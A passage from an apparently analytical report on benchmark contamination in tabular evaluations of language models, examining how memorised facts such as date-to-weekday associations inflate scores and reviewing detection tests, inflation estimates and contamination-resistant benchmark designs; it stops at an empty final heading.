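Silvestri and colleagues call a model contaminated if it does significantly better than chance on the real table. Their final list has six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. All six counted as contaminated on Titanic and Adult (an older census table), five on Credit and four on Iris. No model counted as contaminated on the other four public tables or the synthetic one.

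The researchers deliberately set this bar low, and it seems too low for the Adult table. Qwen-32B scored 55% on rows they had just made up, so much of its 71% on the real rows probably did not come from memorisation. On the real table, none of the six models did significantly better than simple programs that chose options by how common their values were.

One sample question describes a married man with a professional degree who works 67 hours a week, and hides his age, occupation and capital loss. In one option he is a professional aged 39. In the others he is a clerk aged 82 or a farming or fishing worker aged 37, 62 or 84. You can make a good guess without having seen the table. The coded version removes the clue by replacing the occupation with "c1". A fall from 71% to 12% could therefore occur as easily because the codes remove meaning as because they prevent the model from recalling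 the table. Codes can even help, as they did for Llama-70B on Diabetes, which a loss of recall cannot explain.

Rewording a test does not reveal task leakage, because the memorised fact does not depend on the test's wording. If you rename Workout_Date "Date of session", a model that has memorised that 30 November 2021 was a Tuesday can still use that fact. A stable score after rewording is some evidence against memorisation of the table, but not against task leakage. Replacing the dates with codes would make the memorised fact useless, but it would also prevent a model that calculates weekdays from answering.

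An auditor using the multiple-choice test could also mistake task leakage for exposure to the dataset. Suppose the auditor hides the date of a Tuesday workout and offers five dates. About one in seven of the wrong dates will also be a Tuesday. A model that can match dates to weekdays, but was not trained on the Peloton data, can rule out the other weekdays and guess among the Tuesdays. It will be right 75% of the time ((1 − (6/7)⁵) / (5/7)), which is far above chance, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model had been trained on the table.

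### Asking for the table word for word

Bordt and colleagues also provide a free program, tabmemcheck, with four tests of verbatim memory. In the header test, the model receives the first rows of a file and must produce the next ones. The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file, and the first token test requires only the start of the next row. In the feature completion test, the model must fill in one hidden, highly distinctive value, such as a name.

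Reproducing a table is close to proof that at least part of it was in the model's training data, because nobody could predict a long series of measurements. GPT-4 could reproduce all of Iris and Wine. Failing to reproduce a table is much weaker evidence that the model was not trained on it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised the opening rows of Adult but showed no sign of having memorised later ones, perhaps because web pages and code notebooks often display only the first few rows. When Silvestri and colleagues ran the row completion test on Adult, none of six models completed a single row in 250 attempts.

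*Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024) reports that, in tabmemcheck tests on 13 public tables, at least one model showed partial memorisation of 62% of them. It cautions that a model may have seen the others even though prompting did not extract them. Ronval and colleagues detected contamination less often when they required exact values than when they asked about a table's name or columns. They add that some companies filter their models' output, which could hide memorised text.

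A model can fail all these tests even if it has memorised every association, and with task leakage an auditor should expect it to. To continue the Peloton file, the model would have to produce the next workout's identifier, timestamp and instructor, none of which it has seen. Even if it always gave the right weekday and had a 50% chance of getting each of ten other fields right, it would complete only about one row in 1,000. Feature completion would not detect the leakage either, because it targets distinctive values and a weekday has only seven possible values.

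Another way to look for memorised tables is to examine the probabilities a model gives their text. German, Antebi and colleagues (2026), in *Tab-MIA*, trained four open models on half of a collection of tables, then used methods based on these probabilities to distinguish that half from the rest. After three passes through the tables, the methods scored close to 0.9 in most cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These methods test for tables rather than individual facts, and they can't be used on models that don't provide the probabilities.

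### Using data from after the cutoff

Bordt and colleagues compared a model's answers for dates before and after its cutoff, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues did with GPT-4o. They gave GPT-4 the values of the NASDAQ share index for 20 days and asked for the next day's value. The model's typical error was 0.07% in 2020, before its cutoff, and 1.30% in 2022, after it. Repeating the previous day's value would have been slightly better in 2022, with an error of 1.20%. Since 2020 included a stock market crash, an error of 0.07% is hard to explain except by memory.

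This works because nobody could write down the price before the day was over. The fact itself has to be new, because a new record can contain old facts. Calendars printed years ago already show that 12 January 2027 is a Tuesday, so a model could give the weekday of a workout logged on that date without having seen the log.

| Association | When someone could first write it down | Do new records remove the leakage? |
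|---|---|---|
| Date → weekday | Centuries ahead | No |
| Postcode → region | When the postal service assigns the code | Only for new codes |
| Pokémon → type | When the makers reveal the creature | Only for new creatures |
| Asset and date → closing price | At the end of the day | Yes |

New records of old facts are still useful because they rule out copies of the test. Suppose an auditor collects film reviews written next month and asks a model to name each film's director from the title. The reviews can't be in the training data, and a director can't be calculated from a title. If the model gets the older films right, it must have learned the answers from something other than the test. Of all the tests that need only prompts, this comes closest to showing task leakage. It can't do the same for weekdays, because a model could calculate the weekday from the date.

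The auditor needs to check that the data are new to the model. Bordt and colleagues treated Spaceship Titanic, a table released in 2022, as new to GPT-4. But the version they used for the prediction tests had training data up to December 2023, so their evidence was its failure to complete the table from memory. Ronval and colleagues tested the same version and found signs of prior knowledge of the table. Another of the supposedly new tables, on intensive care, came from patient data published in 2018.

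Ronval and colleagues found no sign that any of the 15 models they tested had memorised a thyroid cancer table released long after the models' cutoffs, which suggests that these tests rarely raise false alarms. Auditors of current models should also turn off web search, because it gives a model access to information published after its cutoff.

### What each test can detect

| Test | Complete overlap or label exposure | Semantic duplicates | Task leakage |
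|---|---|---|---|
| Key alone, then everything else | Yes, but task leakage gives the same result | Only if one input settles the answer | Yes, if nobody could guess or calculate the answer |
| Rewording | Yes, if the score falls | Rarely, since the wording already differs | No |
| Replacing names with codes | Unclear, since a fall may be lost meaning | Unclear, for the same reason | Unclear, for the same reason |
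| Verbatim completion | Yes, if the model succeeds | No | No |
| Probabilities of the text | Yes, at least after repeated training | Unclear | No |
| New records of old facts | Yes, if the score falls | Only if the new items differ in content | Yes, if the score stays high and nobody could guess or calculate the answer |
| New records of new facts | Yes, if the score falls | Only if the new items differ in content | Yes, if the score falls, but copies give the same result |

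## Measuring how much leakage raises a score

A corpus search or a prompt test can show that a model had an answer in memory, but not how many points the memory was worth. That quantity is the inflation of the score, which is the observed score minus the score that the same model would get without the leaked association:

*I* = *S* − *S*₀

An auditor gets *S* by running the test but has to estimate *S*₀, because it is the score of a model that nobody has trained. For the Peloton workouts, that model would be a Tabula-8B that never learned which weekday goes with which date but learned everything else. Different methods substitute different things for that model, and their results range from 5 to 78 points.

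In a benchmark of *D* datasets that all count equally, the inflation of the average score is

*Ī* = (1/*D*) Σᵢ (*S*ᵢ − *S*₀ᵢ)

A single leaky dataset therefore raises the average by its own inflation divided by *D*.

### An upper limit from the baseline

The easiest substitute for *S*₀ is the majority-class baseline. Tabula-8B's lift over that baseline on the Peloton workouts was 78.2 points. The inflation is also 78.2 points if the model would only have matched the baseline without the memorised dates, and smaller if it could have calculated some of the weekdays. The lift is therefore an upper limit on the inflation, unless the model would have scored below the baseline. That limit is approximate, because Tabula-8B failed to beat the baseline on 65 of the 165 datasets that Gorla and Puduppully tested.

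The mean lift over those 165 datasets was 14.6 points, and Peloton supplies 78.2 / 165 = 0.47 of them, or about 3%. Peloton weighs more among the 119 classification datasets, which exclude the quartile tasks and have a mean lift of only 6.5 points. Without Peloton, that mean becomes

(119 × 6.5 − 78.2) / 118 = 5.9

When Gorla and Puduppully drop five suspect classification datasets (Peloton, the women's employment data, the Udemy courses and two on Pokémon), the mean lift falls from 6.5 to 4.3 points. This probably overcorrects, because they also say the Udemy task is likely to be ordinary text classification. Putting Udemy back gives a mean of about 4.9. Dropping a dataset also removes any points the model would have earned on it without leakage.

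The median lift barely changes, from 0.0 to −0.1, so Tabula-8B was about level with the baseline on a typical classification dataset, with or without the suspect ones. But the median is a poor measure of inflation because it depends only on the order of the datasets. It would hardly change if Peloton's lift were 5 points instead of 78. A few very leaky datasets can therefore raise the mean by several points without changing the median.

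### Comparing with a model that never saw the tables

A model with the same starting point but different training is a better substitute for *S*₀ than a baseline. Gorla and Puduppully used Alpaca, which was fine-tuned from Llama 3-8B like Tabula-8B, but on 50,000 general instructions instead of tables. They gave every model the same rows and worked examples, changing only the surrounding template.

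| Model | Mean accuracy on 119 classification datasets | Mean lift |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 47.7% | −9.4 points |
| Alpaca | 58.6% | 1.6 points |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | 6.5 points |

Gorla and Puduppully calculate that general instruction training accounts for 69% of the improvement from Llama to Tabula-8B, and that Alpaca recovers 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. These percentages understate how much the tables helped. The majority-class baseline averages about 57% on these datasets, so a program that always gave the most frequent answer would recover 90% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. Most of Alpaca's improvement over Llama only brings it up to the baseline. Alpaca's lift over the baseline, the measure the paper recommends, is only a quarter of Tabula-8B's.

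Documented contamination does not explain much of the difference either. Without the five suspect datasets, Tabula-8B's lead over Alpaca shrinks from 4.9 points to 4.1. The remaining 4.1 points may come from practice with rows written as text, from real skill, or from contamination that nobody has looked for. Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 only for the datasets with the highest accuracy. They did not examine a dataset of Indian Premier League cricket matches from 2008 to 2016, on which Tabula-8B's lift was 80.0 points, more than on Peloton. Match results are widely published, so it would be worth searching T4 for this dataset too.

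### Two answers for Peloton

On the Peloton workouts, Llama 3-8B scored 0.6%, Alpaca 21.2%, Alpaca+Q 94.2% and Tabula-8B 99.4%, against a majority-class baseline of 21.2%. Alpaca+Q's score is surprising because its extra training examples covered only quartile prediction, in datasets on subjects such as insurance, house prices and anime, and cannot have taught it the weekdays of hundreds of dates. Llama 3-8B must already have been able to recall or work out most of those weekdays, and the extra training let Alpaca+Q use that ability.

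The answer therefore depends on whether the auditor wants to measure how much knowing the dates raised the score, whatever their source, or only how much T4 added. Knowing the dates from any source added at most about 78 points. The best available estimate of T4's contribution is Tabula-8B's 5.2-point lead over Alpaca+Q, which adds only 0.03 points to the average over 165 datasets.

Even the 5.2-point lead may not come from dates that Tabula-8B learned from T4. Tabula-8B had far more practice with the format than Alpaca+Q. According to the exposure calculation, it may also never have been trained to predict the weekday of 30 November 2021. If the same is true of many other dates, the lead more likely comes from general practice with the format.

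The same comparison is possible for other datasets on which Tabula-8B did very well:

| Dataset | Lead over the baseline | Lead over Alpaca | Lead over Alpaca+Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peloton workouts | 78.2 points | 78.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Pokémon types | 85.0 points | 10.8 points | 2.2 points |
| Udemy courses | 67.9 points | 5.3 points | 0.7 points |
| Bitcoin closing price | 72.9 points | 66.5 points | 16.2 points |

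A match in the corpus is a poor guide to how much leakage raises a score, as the Pokémon row shows. T4 contained the correct type for all 98 of the examples that Gorla and Puduppully looked up, yet Alpaca+Q got 96.8% of the test right without T4. Pokémon types are common on the web, and Llama had learned most of them before it was trained on tables.

### Stock prices and other quartile tasks

For the quartile tasks, Gorla and Puduppully set aside 20 datasets to train Alpaca+Q and compared the models on the remaining 26. Tabula-8B's mean lift was 34.0 points, Alpaca's was 5.6 and Alpaca+Q's was 25.8. Training on the format therefore closed 71% of the gap between Alpaca and Tabula-8B.

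| Quartile datasets | Tabula-8B's lift | Alpaca+Q's lift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 on stocks and other financial data | 66.1 points | 48.2 points | 17.9 points |
| 14 on other subjects | 6.5 points | 6.7 points | −0.1 points |

Tabula-8B's 17.9-point lead over Alpaca+Q is the best evidence that training on T4 raised its scores by exposing it to answers, because the lead appears where copies of the test records are common and disappears elsewhere. Alpaca+Q's unfamiliarity with financial data is an unlikely explanation, since its training included gold prices and the share price of the games company Roblox.

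Some of the lead may still reflect skill. The inputs usually include the adjusted closing price, so a model that is better at comparing a number with the limits of a quartile will score higher. Results on the 14 other datasets don't rule this out, because few of those datasets have an input that reveals the answer, and neither model did much better than the baseline on them.

The financial datasets also raise the benchmark's average far more than Peloton does. Together they account for 12 × 66.1 / 165 = 4.8 of the 14.6 points, about ten times Peloton's share. If only the lead over Alpaca+Q counts as inflation, they account for 1.3 points. So label exposure looks like a much bigger problem for this benchmark than task leakage, although the researchers confirmed task leakage in one dataset and did not search for it systematically.

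### The developers' own check

Gardner and colleagues also looked for an effect of contamination. The looser version of their column-name check flagged 102 of the 329 datasets in their five benchmarks. They say the search covered all 1.55 million tables in T4, but elsewhere they give T4's size as 4 million, so the search may have missed some.

They then looked for inflation in two ways. First, they plotted Tabula-8B's accuracy on each dataset against the number of suspected copies and found no clear relation. Second, they compared the flagged datasets with the rest, which they call decontaminated. Tabula-8B and the other models scored higher on the decontaminated datasets. Tabula-8B's lead over XGBoost, a conventional method that learned only from each dataset's own examples, was also larger on those datasets.

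This is weak evidence that contamination had no effect. XGBoost never saw T4, so its higher scores on the decontaminated datasets show that those datasets were easier. Gardner and colleagues suggest this is because the check mostly flags datasets with generic column names, while the others tend to have more informative ones. A language model can use informative names but XGBoost cannot, so this difference alone would widen Tabula-8B's lead on the decontaminated datasets, which could hide a real effect of contamination on the flagged ones.

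The comparison is even less informative about task leakage. A date and its weekday can appear in T4 whether or not any table there has the test's column names. If task leakage is equally common among flagged and decontaminated datasets, it raises both averages by the same amount and the difference between them is zero. If it is more common among decontaminated datasets, contamination will seem to lower scores.

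Peloton is probably in the decontaminated group, but the published results for individual datasets do not show which ones the check flagged. Its table seems to be absent from T4, but another customer's exported workouts, if T4 contains them, would have the same columns and trigger the check. Anyone with access to T4 can settle the question by searching for a table with all of Peloton's columns. If Peloton is in the decontaminated group, it adds at most 78.2 / 227 = 0.3 points to the group's average, too little to notice in a graph.

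Gardner and colleagues also write that comparing Tabula-8B with Llama 3-8B controls for any test data in Llama's training, because both models share that training. The Peloton scores show how this control can fail. Llama scored 0.6%, far below random guessing, so it must have had trouble with the format, and its score is almost no evidence of what it had learned. Subtracting that score would attribute to T4 what Llama had already learned. A control model has to be able to use what it has learned, and Alpaca+Q comes closer to that than the original Llama does.

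### Adding duplicates to training on purpose

All of these comparisons require guessing what differs between two models or two groups of datasets. Experimenters can avoid this guesswork by adding the test material to training themselves.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of semantic duplicates at a rate they consider realistic. They had found that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples were duplicates of a typical MBPP problem. They applied this rate to MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. They split its 250 puzzles into two halves and wrote four reworded versions of each puzzle in one half. The contaminated training set had these 500 duplicates and 9,500 ordinary examples, and the clean set had 10,000 ordinary examples. They trained three models on each set for ten passes and tested them on the original puzzles.

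| Model | Gain on puzzles with duplicates in training | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

Each model's gain is the difference between the scores of its contaminated and clean versions. Olmo's gain on the other half of the puzzles is overstated because its clean version got worse. After five passes, the two versions were indistinguishable on those puzzles, but the clean one then dropped from 57.4% to 51.0%. Compared with the clean version's score at five passes, the contaminated version gained about 5 points. The contamination rate is realistic only for each puzzle taken separately, because all 125 puzzles had duplicates, which together made up 5% of the training set.

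The effect differed on other benchmarks, so an auditor cannot correct their scores by subtracting the 10 points measured on MuSR. In separate experiments with heavier training on duplicates, Olmo 3 gained about 20 points on both halves of MuSR and 7 points on unseen MBPP problems. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, most kinds of duplicate made little difference, and one kind lowered accuracy by almost 9 points on both halves. Olmo's earlier training had included about half of ZebraLogic, which makes that result harder to interpret.

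The gains on the other half are another reason not to apply these figures to task leakage. Practice on reworded puzzles can help a model solve new ones, but memorising which weekday a date fell on helps only with that date. With task leakage, nearly all of the gain should appear on questions about facts in the training data.

### Planting invented facts

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) came closer to task leakage by planting facts that a model could not work out. One type of task asks for a short Python function, for example one that selects all records whose value is at least some threshold. The prompt gives four possible thresholds, such as 3, 5, 7 and 9, and an invented key. A private registry assigns one threshold to each key, and the prompt does not reveal which. Other tasks do the same for database queries. A model that does not know the registry has to guess, and is right about 25% of the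 time.

There were 1,024 tasks of each type. Singh trained one version of a model on the facts behind half of them and another version on the facts behind the other half. Each task therefore has one score with its fact in the training data and one without, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. This design comes close to measuring *S* and *S*₀ directly.

| Model and type of task | Accuracy without the fact | Accuracy with the fact | Inflation |
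|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 points |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 points |

Perfect recall would have raised accuracy by 75 points. If a model recalls a share *r* of the facts and guesses the rest, then

*r* = (*S* − *S*₀) / (100 − *S*₀)

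This gives 14% for Gemma on database queries and between 4% and 10% for the other three. The models had seen each fact 64 times, so repetition did not guarantee recall. However, Singh ran the added training at between 28% and 44% of its full strength and sampled answers with some randomness. The effect is well established here, but it might be much larger or smaller with other settings.

Half of the training records also contained the test's own prompt with the right answer, and the other half contained a direct question about the key, so the facts were not in unrelated documents. By the usual definitions this is label exposure. The result still gives a hint about task leakage, because scores rose even when the wording changed. The gains were 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrased tasks and 2.8 to 5.6 points on tasks with renamed tables, columns or fields. The key stayed the same throughout, just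 as a date stays the same when it appears in a different kind of table.

### How many repetitions it takes

Rewording had the opposite result in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. MATH has 5,000 competition problems, and the model must write out a solution to each. Scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models up to 10 copies, then rose sharply at about 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains disappeared.

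The contrast with Singh is most likely due to the length of the answer. To reproduce a solution of several hundred tokens, the model must follow the memorised text from start to finish, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that recall got worse as solutions got longer. Randomness in choosing each word also lowered the scores of contaminated models more. At the usual setting for full randomness, scores fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated models, compared with about 2 for models with few or no copies. Model size may also matter, since Singh's smallest model is about 20 times as large as the largest one here.

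A weekday is a single word, so it should take fewer than 100 repetitions to raise a weekday score. The same experiments give some support for this. Even one copy of MATH in the training data made the correct solutions much more probable in nearly all the models, and the researchers extrapolated that no amount of training on clean text would have made them as probable. The scores did not rise, because a model has to get hundreds of words right to produce a full solution. When a model chooses between seven weekdays, a small change in probability can be enough to change its answer.

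Later training can also weaken the effect of contamination, as Schaeffer and colleagues found when they trained some models on up to 16 times as much text without adding more copies of the test. It is therefore hard to estimate how many points a given number of matches adds to a score without also knowing how much other text the model was trained on.

### The missing experiment

None of these three studies placed isolated facts in unrelated documents, so there is no direct measurement of how much task leakage raises a score. Gorla and Puduppully mention a possible causal test, machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a trained model. They add that current methods are not reliable for a corpus as large as T4.

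Retraining would be simpler. Gardner and colleagues released their code and data, and their final training run took six days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Researchers could randomly divide the dates in the Peloton test into two groups. They would train one copy of the model after deleting the weekday from every T4 record that contains a date in the first group, and another copy after doing the same for the second group. Each date would then have two scores, one from a model whose T4 data stated its weekday and one from a model whose data did not. Both copies would still get practice in predicting weekdays, so the difference between the scores would come from the facts themselves.

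This design would measure only what T4 added to Llama's knowledge, and Alpaca+Q's score suggests that the gain is 5 points or less. Distinguishing 94% from 99% takes about 210 questions by the formula used earlier for the calendar tests, so the Peloton data may well be large enough.

To measure the full effect, researchers need facts that no model has been trained on. They could invent several thousand postcodes and assign each at random to one of ten regions. Training documents such as delivery logs, school lists and weather tables would mention a postcode and its region in passing, but would contain no questions about them. Researchers would then test whether the model can give the region for each postcode in a customer table, a type of document in which these postcodes never appeared during training.

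The comparison should follow Singh, with two copies of the model that each learn half of the facts. For the half that a copy is not meant to learn, its documents should still mention the postcodes but leave out the regions. Otherwise the copy would do worse on those postcodes partly because they were unfamiliar. Both copies would also need practice with the test format on other data, since a model can have learned the answers and still fail, as Llama did on Peloton.

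The most useful things to vary are the ones that make the Peloton case hard to judge:

- the number of documents that state each fact, for example 1, 10, 100 and 1,000
- whether these are separate tables or many rows of one table
- whether training requires the model to predict the region or only to read it

With ten regions, guessing would score about 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13%, the researchers would need about 1,800 facts at each level of repetition. For a rise to 20%, they would need only about 200. A university group could fine-tune an existing model on documents like these. The results might not apply to facts that appear in a model's original training data, among trillions of other tokens.

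## Building and reporting tests that memory cannot answer

When a benchmark maker finds that a model can answer a task from one memorised fact, they can repair the task in several ways. Each repair changes what the score measures, as the Peloton workouts show.

| Repair | The Peloton task afterwards | What the score would measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the task | None | Nothing | The benchmark loses a job that people want done |
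| Remove the column that gives the answer away | Predict the weekday without the date | Whether the rider has weekly habits | There may be little left to predict |
| Choose a label that needs several columns | Predict the calories burned | Whether the model can combine columns | Even a good model will make errors |
| Invent the rules | Name the day in a made-up six-day cycle | Calculation from stated rules | Useful knowledge no longer counts |
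| Generate the tables | Work out a random timetable from example rows | Learning a pattern from examples | Results may not carry over to real tables |
| Withhold the association from training | Give weekdays that the model has never read | Whether the model can work out a weekday | Only the developer can do it |

Dropping the task is the easiest fix, but a test maker who relies on it may run out of tasks. Gorla and Puduppully advise evaluators to assume that data from widely copied sources, such as share prices and Kaggle competitions, are contaminated unless there is evidence otherwise, and generally to exclude them. UniPredict consists entirely of datasets from Kaggle, a site for sharing data and running prediction contests, so a broad reading of this advice would exclude all of it.

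Removing the date means deleting both Workout_Date and the workout timestamps, which normally include the date. Without them, a model can use only regularities such as a class that the rider always takes on Sundays. If a conventional method trained on many of the rows also stays near the 21% baseline, the other columns contain too little information and the maker should drop the task.

A label that depends on two columns can still leak. For example, a question might ask which weekday falls N days after a workout that lasted N minutes. For a 30-minute workout on 30 November 2021, a model can recall that the date was a Tuesday and count forward 30 days to a Thursday. Calories burned would be a better label, assuming the table records them, because no public source lists them for this rider. Workout length alone will still predict calories fairly well, so the test maker should measure a model's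 improvement over the best single-column lookup, built on separate rows, rather than over the majority class. In the original task, looking up the date in a calendar scores 100%, so no model could show any improvement.

The prompt could state an invented rule, such as that a studio names its days Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm, Fir and Oak in rotation, starting with Ash on 1 January 2021. 30 November comes 333 days later, which is 55 full cycles and 3 days, so it is an Elm day. Remembering that it was a Tuesday does not help. This works like the invented calendars used to diagnose recall, but the answers to a permanent benchmark may end up in training data after it is published, so the maker can vary the length of the cycle and the name of the first day. Cycles of 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 11 days give 49 versions, enough for a new one with every release.

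A program that generates new rows also has to generate the rule that determines the answers. However many workouts it invents, a model can still answer from memorised dates if the weekdays come from the real calendar. The program could, for example, assign a random day to each combination of instructor and discipline. The prompt would then need more than the four example rows used in the Peloton evaluation, because four rows show at most four of the seven days.

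A developer who controls the training corpus could permanently reserve some dates for testing by deleting every mention of their weekdays, as in the retraining experiment. The reserved dates should form long blocks, such as a whole year. If the developer removed only 30 November 2021, a model that had read that the 29th was a Monday would only need to count forward one day. The deletion also has to cover every stage of training.

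### Rewriting the evidence

Benchmark makers can also put invented facts into an existing test. *LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) automates this for tests in which a model answers questions from long documents. The score should reflect how well the model reads, but the model may already know the answers. On HotpotQA, where questions draw on several documents, GPT-4o answered 41% correctly without seeing the documents.

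The system first uses a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to flag suspect questions. It flags a question if the model answers it correctly without the documents, fails on a reworded version, or still gives the original answer after the question is changed to contradict the original. Next, it searches the documents for passages similar to the model's reasoning and checks that the model can answer from those passages alone. It then writes several versions of the passages with a false answer. In the paper's illustration, Dubai becomes Mars. The system puts one version back among the documents, so the correct answer is now "Mars" and a model that relies on memory will answer "Dubai".

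To choose among the versions, the system looks for the highest value of

PPL(*q*) − PPL(*q* | *C*′)

Here *q* is the question, *C*′ is the rewritten passage, and PPL is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Fang and colleagues interpret a high value as a strong contradiction of the model's knowledge. But the value is high whenever the passage makes the question easier to predict, so it seems closer to a measure of the passage's relevance.

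They also tried a simpler version that rewrote the evidence around a random alternative answer. The results on HotpotQA were:

| Model | Without documents | Original documents | Random rewriting | Counterfactual rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 69% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 71% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37% | 60% | 43% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27% | 65% | 50% | 43% |

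Each model's score fell by less than the share of questions it could answer without documents, so lost recall could explain the whole fall. Rewriting could also have lowered scores by damaging the questions, since other documents may still state the original answer, and a chain of facts may stop making sense once one of them changes. A control is missing in which the same rewriting is applied to questions about invented people and places, which no model can remember. If scores fell on those as well, the rewriting itself would be making the test harder. Some scores rose on other benchmarks, including Qwen2.5-7B's on MuSiQue, a similar benchmark, from 23% to 33%.

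The system revised between 61% and 81% of the questions in the four benchmarks it processed. These figures are not leakage rates, because a model can fail a reworded question through an ordinary mistake.

LastingBench addresses memorised facts, because recall gives the wrong answer no matter where the model learned the fact. However, the Peloton rows have no supporting passage to rewrite. A test maker would have to add one, such as a notice that the studio's records list 30 November 2021 as a Friday. The model could then answer by reading the notice, so the test would measure whether it follows the text over its memory instead of whether it can do calendar arithmetic.

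### Protecting the test from copying

The position paper *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) argues that developers should be able to run a public benchmark but not train on it. When a model reads a prompt, it stores vectors for every token, known as the KV cache, and uses them as it writes its answer. With this cache and one more vector, from its next-to-last layer, the model can answer without the text that training would require. The paper therefore proposes publishing these vectors instead of the questions, along with the answers in plain text.

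One model cannot directly use another model's vectors, so the benchmark maker would encode the questions with a widely used "anchor" model, and testers would convert the vectors for other models. The paper cites experiments in which researchers joined parts of different models or transferred small additions between them, but it does not test a whole benchmark encoded this way.

Storage is manageable, since compression could reduce the cache for 100,000 tokens from 50 GB to about 350 MB for one version of Llama 2. Keeping the questions secret is harder. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can recover text from the caches of some older designs, though much less easily from newer ones. A simpler attack may also work. The cache lets the anchor model continue from the question, so anyone who has that model could add a request to repeat the question word for word. Withholding the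 anchor model, which the paper suggests for sensitive data, would make this attack more difficult.

Even a perfect encoding would not stop task leakage. A model that receives the Peloton question as vectors can still use the memorised fact that 30 November 2021 was a Tuesday. The encoding would also make an audit harder, because outsiders could not read the questions to see which facts to search for.

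A model can also answer questions in a hidden test set using facts memorised from unrelated training data. Çelik and Purucker argue that a fair comparison of language models with other methods for tables would need datasets that researchers cannot see, and they admit that this would hold back open research. But even a hidden table of workouts would use the public calendar, which a model may have memorised.

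Checks for copied questions have meanwhile become more precise. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a benchmark question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, along with their reference solutions. When the researchers marked every reproduced question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last.

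The corrected score is deliberately harsh, because a model might have solved some of those problems anyway. Marking matched items wrong would be even harsher for task leakage. If every Peloton date appeared in the corpus, the corrected score would be zero whatever the model could do. It is better to report accuracy separately for items whose fact the search found and items whose fact it did not. A gap between the two would not by itself show that the model relied on memory, since well-documented facts may also be easier to work out.

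| Proposal | Does it stop a model using copied test items? | Does it stop a model using memorised facts? |
|---|---|---|
| LastingBench | Yes, until the rewritten version is itself copied | Yes |
| Encoded questions | Yes, if nobody can recover the text | No |
| Hidden test sets | Yes, while they stay hidden | Only if the facts are private too |
| New questions after the training cutoff | Yes, until later models train on them | Only if the facts are new too |
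| Marking reproduced items wrong | It corrects the score afterwards | No |

### Models trained on generated tables

Developers can also remove recall from the model instead of the test. Prior Labs' tabular model, TabPFN, learns from tables generated by a program, so its training data did not include the weekday of any real date. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the company's September report on a new version, ranks that version first on TabArena and BeyondArena, two current benchmarks for tabular data. According to the report, a slower, more accurate mode also works without language models, real data or internet search.

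A model like this could still score 100% on weekdays, because its input might include the answer. BeyondArena's standard preparation converts each date into ten numbers, including the weekday, according to *Beyond IID* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark. The model would then only have to match the weekday's number to its name.

Outside knowledge can also enter through text columns. BeyondArena converts text into vectors with the language model Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The studies of economic figures found that such vectors can contain memorised facts. *Beyond IID* compares these vectors with TF-IDF, an older method based only on how often pieces of text occur. The language model's vectors worked better for short texts and generally worse for long ones, while the ranking of the tabular models barely changed. The advantage on short texts could come from remembered facts about names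 or from a better grasp of words. An auditor could find out which by replacing the real names with invented ones.

Developers who generate their training data can still tune a model to a benchmark, which is training on the test task rather than recall. Prior Labs adjusted its generator to produce more tables with many columns, columns with many categories, or test rows from groups absent in training. BeyondArena reports separate results for these kinds of table.

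### What tabular benchmarks check

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected the 51 datasets in *TabArena* by hand from 1,053 candidates. BeyondArena selected 142 from 1,128. Both exclude data that come from a deterministic function, and TabArena also excludes datasets in which earlier processing has irreversibly leaked information. BeyondArena also excludes trivial tasks, where all untuned models either make no errors or consistently get the same better-than-random score. It removed one of TabArena's datasets because every model had solved it perfectly.

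These rules would probably exclude the Peloton task. The weekday is a deterministic function of the date, and once the preparation step has supplied it, every model should score 100%. But the rules would not exclude a task that only a language model can answer from memory. If the task were to predict the director of each film in a table, a conventional method would do badly and a language model trained on film reviews would do well, so the task would not count as trivial. Neither benchmark's selection criteria require searching any model's training data for facts that would answer a task.

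That is understandable while neither leaderboard includes language models, but Çelik and Purucker think both probably will in future. They expect that hidden test sets will become necessary anyway as closed tabular models and AI agents spread, and that someone will then pay to add language models. Developers of new models already rely on the two benchmarks. *TabAbax* (2026), a November report on another tabular model, uses both, as does the TabPFN-3.5 report. An association check built into the benchmarks would therefore cover many model reports at once.

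BeyondArena's curators already publish notes on every dataset. Those notes would be a natural place to record which column decides the answer and any search made for the association. Someone would have to make those judgements. The curators tried using AI agents to fill in missing background about datasets, but the agents invented details and judged badly, so people did that work. Gorla and Puduppully are more hopeful that agents will eventually make it practical to search a corpus like T4 exhaustively.

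### What to report

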